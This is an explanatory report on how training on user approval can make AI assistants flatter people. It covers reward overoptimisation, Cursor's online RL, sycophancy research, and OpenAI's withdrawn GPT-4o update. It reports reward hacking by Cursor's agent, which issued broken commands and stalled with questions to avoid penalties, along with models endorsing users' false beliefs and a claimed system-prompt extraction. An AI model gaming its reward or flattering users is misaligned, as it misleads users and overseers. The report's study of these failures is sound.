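Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Best-of-N produces a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, so with four drafts the divergence is 0.64 and the judge's score is also about 0.64. The score peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4, which takes roughly 150 drafts. Beyond that, more drafts make the chosen answer worse on average. The researchers fitted their formula to data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for 60,000.

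Larger reward models and more training data both improved results, although a reward model learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a small one. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not give a better score for the same amount of change in the language model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

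Removing the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. It is also unclear how much data would be enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the dataset size but found no explicit law for its effect.

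A company can also postpone the decline by collecting new judgments as the model changes. In live chats, Nie and colleagues' reward models were only 50% to 55% accurate on comparisons in later batches of data, which is close to guessing. Training on a new batch raised their accuracy on that batch to between 61% and 67%. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations, instead of older ones, increased engagement depth by 10.6%.

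Meta's heart experiment failed differently from version 12. The aggressive version's average classifier score was 33% higher than the baseline's, and real hearts rose by 28%, so the classifier still predicted users' reactions fairly well. But helpfulness and the flow of conversation got worse, and hearts do not measure either. A more accurate reward model might have prevented version 12's failure, but a more accurate predictor of hearts would still have favoured replies that earn hearts over more helpful ones.

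### Accepted code

Coding products have a more plentiful signal. When an editor suggests some code, the programmer either accepts it or doesn't, so every suggestion gets a verdict. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company uses the verdicts for reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

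0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their responses every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

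Programmers can also accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a stricter measure for the company's Copilot assistant, the number of characters that users accept and keep. With a new model, this number rose by 20%, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%. GitHub also says that training on data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

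Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no margins of error for these small changes.

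Cursor's agent also learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. The company closed this loophole by counting those examples as failures. The reward also depended partly on the agent's edits, so the agent began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits that might be penalised. The rate of editing fell until the company changed the reward. Training on hearts, by contrast, had halved the number of questions Meta's assistant asked. The two models changed in opposite directions because their rewards treated questions differently, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

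Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in a live product than in a simulation, because users with work to do will notice it, and each hack then serves as a bug report. The argument is persuasive for broken commands and missing edits, which get in the user's way, but less so for flattery, since a user who enjoys it has no reason to complain.

### What higher engagement does not show

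A randomised test can show that a new model changed what people did, but not whether the change was good for them. Chai counted longer conversations as a success, while Meta's assistant received more heart reactions as it learned to end conversations. A short conversation may mean that the user got an answer or gave up, and a long one is just as ambiguous.

The measures can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found that users with very long sessions came back less often, while the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions. This is a correlation, and different kinds of people may use a chatbot differently. But a company that trains for session length cannot assume that return visits will also increase. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's app, acknowledges that retention may not match what developers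 care about. It uses time spent in the app instead, on the grounds that good conversations hold people's attention for longer.

Short tests make this harder to resolve. Meta measured its AI characters over seven days, long enough to detect curiosity about a new version but not a habit that someone later regrets. Han and colleagues did not report whether the extra hearts led more people to return, and they suggest that the goodbye habit may increase short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement. Even a lasting increase in use would not show whether conversations with a companion character replaced boredom, time with friends, or something else.

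Coding products come closer to measuring a benefit, because code that stays in a project has at least survived some use, though it may still contain undiscovered bugs. For a companion or adviser chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be to ask users weeks later whether the conversations had helped. Neither Chai nor Meta reported doing this in these experiments.

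## How does a slight preference for agreement become sycophancy?

A model can become sycophantic even if the people judging its answers only slightly prefer agreement to correction, because training magnifies small differences in score. Much of the evidence for this preference comes from 2023, when companies trained their assistants largely on crowdworkers' comparisons.

### What judges reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them gave way to users too easily. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 did so least often, on 42%.

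To find out whether human judgments had encouraged sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression used these features to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

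Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would win at most about 56% of the time, all else being equal. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues also compared agreeing responses with truthful ones, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a plain denial 95% of the time. The denials were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me", so part of this margin may reflect a preference for fuller answers. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsements still scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements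 were unusually strong because the researchers had told a model to deceive people and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who compared endorsements with explained corrections, without looking anything up, generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), covers more data and finds a weaker pattern. The researchers point out that an assistant should agree with a user who is right, so they had a language model grade both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

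| Dataset | Judges | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. They add that even data in which users are mostly right might teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

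Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The effect of this seemingly weak preference on a model depends on how strongly training optimizes for it.

### How training magnifies the preference

Shapira and colleagues work out this effect from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each response by e^(β × r) and divides by the total, Z. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and set A to 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Their first theorem gives the change in the share of agreeing answers:

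change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when the answers it favours most, among those the model already gives, tend to agree with the user.

Because every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula can be broken into parts:

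change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief, and each m is the average of e^(β × r) within one group of answers.

Suppose judges prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a score gap of about 0.5. Every correction scores 0 and every agreeing answer scores 0.5. The starting model agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers, and β is 2.

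- An agreeing answer has a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, and a correction has a weight of 1.
- Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.52.
- The change in agreement is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24.

Training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to about 54%. At β = 5, it would reach 84%. The model began by correcting most users, and the judges chose agreement less than two-thirds of the time, but the trained model endorses the false belief more than half the time. With a 59% preference for agreement, as in the two datasets above, the share would rise from 30% to about 47% at β = 2. The 47% is only illustrative, because the 59% includes cases in which the user was right.

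A model that is already certain of the answer changes little, because the factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. If the starting model agrees with the false belief in only 1% of answers, the same training at β = 2 raises this to 2.7%. Certainty does not fully prevent the change, though, since at β = 5 the figure would be 11%.

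When optimisation is weak, the change in sycophancy is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. In the example, this gives 2 × 0.21 × 0.5, or 21 percentage points; the exact figure is 24. Whether sycophancy rises or falls then depends only on the sign of the gap.

The reward gap can arise only from judges' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer, then average them over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap. If the model describes them only roughly, a gap is guaranteed only when the average is large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

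Sycophancy is a bias towards whatever the user believes. Balancing a dataset between users on the two sides of a political dispute would not remove it, because the model could learn to agree with both.

### When a majority for agreement is not enough

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average score, because the scores are log-odds and a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 62% of the time, for a score of 0.49. The other 10% endorse something so alarming that they win only once in 200 comparisons, for a score of −5.3. Judges still prefer agreement in 56% of all comparisons, but the average score of agreeing answers is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 5.3, or −0.09, so very light training would slightly reduce agreement.

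Stronger training would increase agreement. At β = 2, the alarming answers have almost disappeared, the ordinary agreeing answers have become more common, and the overall share of agreement has risen from 30% to 51%. The mean reward gap is therefore a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the effect can change as β grows, and give an opposite example in which a few outstanding corrections eventually outweigh a general advantage for agreement.

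### Testing the theory

To measure how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, Shapira and colleagues used questions from the 2023 study in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. They had language models write 128 answers to each prompt, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three open reward models then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on a minority of prompts, roughly 30% to 40%. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

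The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's answers. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. These results support the theory's prediction about the direction of change but do not test its predictions about the size of the change.

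In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made models less likely to repeat a user's mistaken claim about who wrote a poem, but that the same fault became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The theory can also accommodate this difference. The covariance depends on the starting model's answers, and the two experiments had different starting models, so the same reward model could push them in opposite directions.

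The tests have several weaknesses. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups of answers, so the answers may differ in style as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward models may have given higher scores just for the more encouraging tone. Some prompts contain no real error, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small by commercial standards.

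The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, overoptimisation could strengthen or weaken the drift towards agreement. Under its ideal assumptions, the theory also gives the smallest penalty that would keep agreement from increasing.

### Judging answers to one's own questions

A judge might reward agreement with a false belief because the answer sounds supportive, even if the judge doesn't share the belief, or because the judge holds the same belief and the answer confirms it. Users who judge answers to their own questions hold any false belief they sincerely expressed, while independent raters only sometimes share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models trained on people's judgments of answers to their own prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on independent judgments.

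Who judges the answers could make a large difference. Suppose one person in five believes a certain myth. Believers choose the answer that agrees with the myth 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. A random panel of raters would then choose agreement in 48% of comparisons. If the starting model agreed with the myth in 30% of its answers, training on the panel's judgments at β = 2 would lower this to 27%. But if the judgments came from users who assert the myth, all of them believers, the 80% preference for agreement would raise it to 87%.

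This matters for user feedback because hearts, thumbs and side-by-side choices all come from the person who asked the question. If the conjecture is correct, a company that replaces its raters with users will get a more sycophantic model even if the users are no fonder of flattery than the raters. The effect should be weaker when users quickly find out whether an answer was right. A programmer, for example, might enjoy hearing that her approach is sound, but only until her code fails.

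Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture. A direct test would show the same answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, and compare how often each group chose agreement over correction. Sharma and colleagues' human experiment included only strangers, since none of the crowdworkers was the user who held the misconception.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) offers indirect evidence. It compares users' ratings of their own search conversations with those of outside assessors. In about a third of cases, the user sided with the minority of assessors. People who ask questions seem to judge the answers differently from outsiders, but this does not show that they are more likely to reward agreement.

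The results from Chatbot Arena fit the conjecture better. Its visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with mistaken moral and personal claims. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, the models compared and the instructions to judges, and any of these differences could explain the result.

### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

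Users might also encourage sycophancy without preferring agreement, if they reward a warm tone and warmth makes a model less willing to correct them. For example, training on hearts made Meta's assistant more cheerful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a change of tone alone can affect accuracy.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the new replies. The training used no preference judgments or reward model.

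The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models answered wrongly 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training increased the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad, the difference was 11.9 points.

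With one exception, the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so lost knowledge alone does not explain their errors. Fine-tuning itself does not explain them either. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Asking those two models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also reduced their accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

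Training on user reactions could therefore make a company's model less accurate even if users never preferred a false answer to a true one, as long as they rewarded warmth. It is less clear how large the loss would be in a production system, because the models in this experiment learned only from the rewritten replies, while a company can also reward accuracy, which would counteract some of the effect.

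### Sources other than human preferences

Sycophancy can also begin before RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. This initial sycophancy is the starting share p in the theory. The researchers add that reinforcement learning should have removed it if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, but it remained.

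Replacing human judges with a language model does not necessarily solve the problem, because its grading instructions can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

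The researchers chose 20 values that were especially likely to lead to inappropriate agreement, and trained a small Llama model separately to show each value and, for comparison, its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The difference had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps, as the theory would predict. It was still small, even though the researchers had picked the values to produce it, and training on 20 randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

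A trained model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many assistants store information about a user and add it to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

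The users in this experiment were synthetic, so the effect on real customers may be larger or smaller. But a company that tests its model without stored profiles could underestimate how often the model flatters people who have used it for months.

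## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By 28 April it was withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and, in OpenAI's words, was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company had just added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said this reward had probably contributed to the problem.

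The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints spread quickly on social media. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and decided by Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

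### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short post that announced the rollback, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company does not explain what that signal was or how much weight it lost.

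The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have weakened the primary signal, because any new reward reduces the existing ones' share of the total and because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI is less sure that memory contributed. It had seen stored information about users make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how two changes can be fairly harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the primary reward scores the honest answer one point higher. One change halves the weight of the primary reward. Another adds a thumbs reward that scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. Under strong optimisation pressure (β = 5), the exact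 solution to the RLHF objective gives these results:

| Rewards used in training | Honest answer's lead in score | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward at full weight | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Primary reward at half weight | 0.5 | 7.6% |
| Full primary reward plus thumbs | 0.4 | 12% |
| Half primary reward plus thumbs | −0.1 | 62% |

The model still gives the honest answer about nine times in ten with either change alone, but it usually gives a flattering one with both. However, OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release, so an unexpected interaction between the changes cannot explain why the company released it.

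### Why the launch checks did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to test mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The new model generally did well on them, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

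Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user might cause harm with the model. They also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A model could therefore pass all of them and still overpraise a business plan.

The A/B test came closer to ordinary use, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI later concluded that the test lacked the signals needed to reveal sycophancy. The test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to earn more of them should score well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved.

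The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

### The version called HH

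The New York Times published its investigation in November 2025, with details that OpenAI's posts leave out. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

According to the newspaper, engineers made many candidate versions of the update, picked a handful that scored high for intelligence and safety, and tried these on users in A/B tests. Four employees said a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In its posts, OpenAI does not say that return visits influenced its choice of HH.

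If the employees are right, user approval influenced the update twice, first through the thumbs reward and then through the choice between finished models. That choice could have favoured flattery even without the thumbs reward.

The newspaper also describes a more specific warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as one of sycophancy. The two accounts may describe the same discussions, since OpenAI acknowledges it had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but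 they give different impressions of how much the decision-makers knew.

They also differ on the cause. In the newspaper's account, teams examined HH after the rollback and found that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI lists the thumbs reward as one of several changes that "may have played a part".

### How strong is the case against the thumbs reward?

OpenAI published its explanation only a week after the release reached all users, and called it an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs reward. To isolate it, OpenAI could retrain the same model without that reward, leave everything else unchanged and compare how often the two versions flatter users. Further runs could remove the memory and data changes one at a time. Meta's experiment had this design, but it tested a different signal, heart reactions,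 on a different model.

The thumbs reward may not have been the whole cause, because the version that OpenAI restored was reportedly sycophantic too. OpenAI had released that version, which employees called GG, in late March. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. However, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs data as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from the same ratings in some other way.

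The system prompt may also have contributed. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after OpenAI changed it. He said the original told the model to match the user's vibe, and the replacement told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI's posts confirm the change but do not give the wording. If the extracted text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from an instruction that the company could change overnight.

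It is also unclear how most users felt about the update. People in the A/B test liked it, while those who complained online were a self-selected group. Perhaps flattery is pleasant at first and becomes irritating over several days. This would fit OpenAI's statement that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It would also fit the experience of Goldman, who enjoyed hearing that her outline ideas were "amazing" until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Or most users may never have minded. A longer A/B test would have caught the problem only in the first case.

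The evidence that the launch checks failed is therefore stronger than the evidence for what caused the flattery. OpenAI admits that it relied on users' approval and released a model that it soon judged unacceptable. The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, and theory would predict such an effect, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery it produced.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

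OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its earlier post, it had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities.

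OpenAI kept its promise about personalities. By late 2025, customers could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and OpenAI (2026) describes further controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The company also publishes a running list of changes, *Model Release Notes*, which includes fairly small ones, such as the removal of an editing feature called canvas from two models.

The evidence about testing is less direct. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they don't show whether it has ever held back a model because of its personality, and a company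 has little reason to announce a version it decided not to release.

A sycophancy test can also miss sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. A model could then pass the new launch test and still tell people what they want to hear in subtler ways.

The promise to favour long-term satisfaction is the hardest to assess, and the company's commercial goals conflict with it. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for healthy engagement and pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is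 useful. Return visits may often show this, but HH reportedly did well on them too.

One proposal for reducing heavy use took months to reach the product. A study by OpenAI and MIT, published online in March 2025, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside. It added the reminders after reports of severe effects on some users.

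### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The outcry was so strong that Altman restored the model within days, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026). OpenAI says that some paying subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI had made ChatGPT less flattering after complaints in April and made later models warmer after the August outcry, both times hearing mainly from people who felt strongly enough to protest.

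OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure may understate the model's appeal, because many of the users counted may have been unable to choose it. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users had lost access in August. The New York Times reported 800 million weekly users in November 2025, and even 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people.

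More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), and some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Organisations with business, enterprise or education plans could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

The campaign was still active eight months later. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a 7 October proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained network. Supporters could then run GPT-4o themselves, without OpenAI's training data or methods. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company planned to shut down the oldest on 23 October. On 14 October it gave notice that it would shut down two other dated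 versions on 14 January 2027, according to its published schedule.

### Lawsuits that cite sycophancy

Families, former users and state governments have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, and several of the complaints allege that sycophancy was a defect or a deliberate design choice.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had created a "sycophantic, psychological dependence" in their son and given him instructions for his suicide (complaint summarised in Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). In December, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, also sued. Its lawyers claim that ChatGPT accumulated his delusions in its memory and sycophantically confirmed them (press release from the law firm Hagens Berman, *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following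 Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*).

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt, alleges in a July 2026 lawsuit that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ and fuelled his delusions to keep him engaged (Reuters, *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'*, 2026). OpenAI has said that it trains its models to direct people towards help if they express an intention to harm themselves.

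On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. By then, the company faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Eight more state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

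Most of these claims concern GPT-4o as people used it before and after the update that OpenAI withdrew. The update was available for less than a week, while the Raine and Soelberg complaints describe months of conversations. Soelberg died in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore reveal little about the thumbs reward unless the evidence included the company's own comparisons between versions.

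## Does what users approve of serve their interests?

Users who tried the April 2025 GPT-4o update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. Both reactions make sense if people sometimes approve of answers that leave them worse off. They may enjoy a reply that they would not have chosen on reflection, or they may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Researchers have tested for both effects, but most of their experiments cover only a single conversation.

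### Endorsement after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used three sets of prompts to measure how often 11 AI models endorse what their users have done. They counted only answers that took an explicit position on the user's action. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models approved about 87% of the time and people 39%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers picked only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those authors 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

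Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as models affirming users' actions 49% more often than people do. This seems to mean percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. The figures exclude answers that took no clear side. On the general requests, a typical model gave only 885 answers that did take a side, so the 87% covers less than a third of its advice. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, and newer ones may behave differently.

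The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, the live-chat experiment, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

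| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, endorsement left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

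People still preferred the endorsing chatbot. In the live chats, they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. A company that trained a model on such ratings would train it to endorse users.

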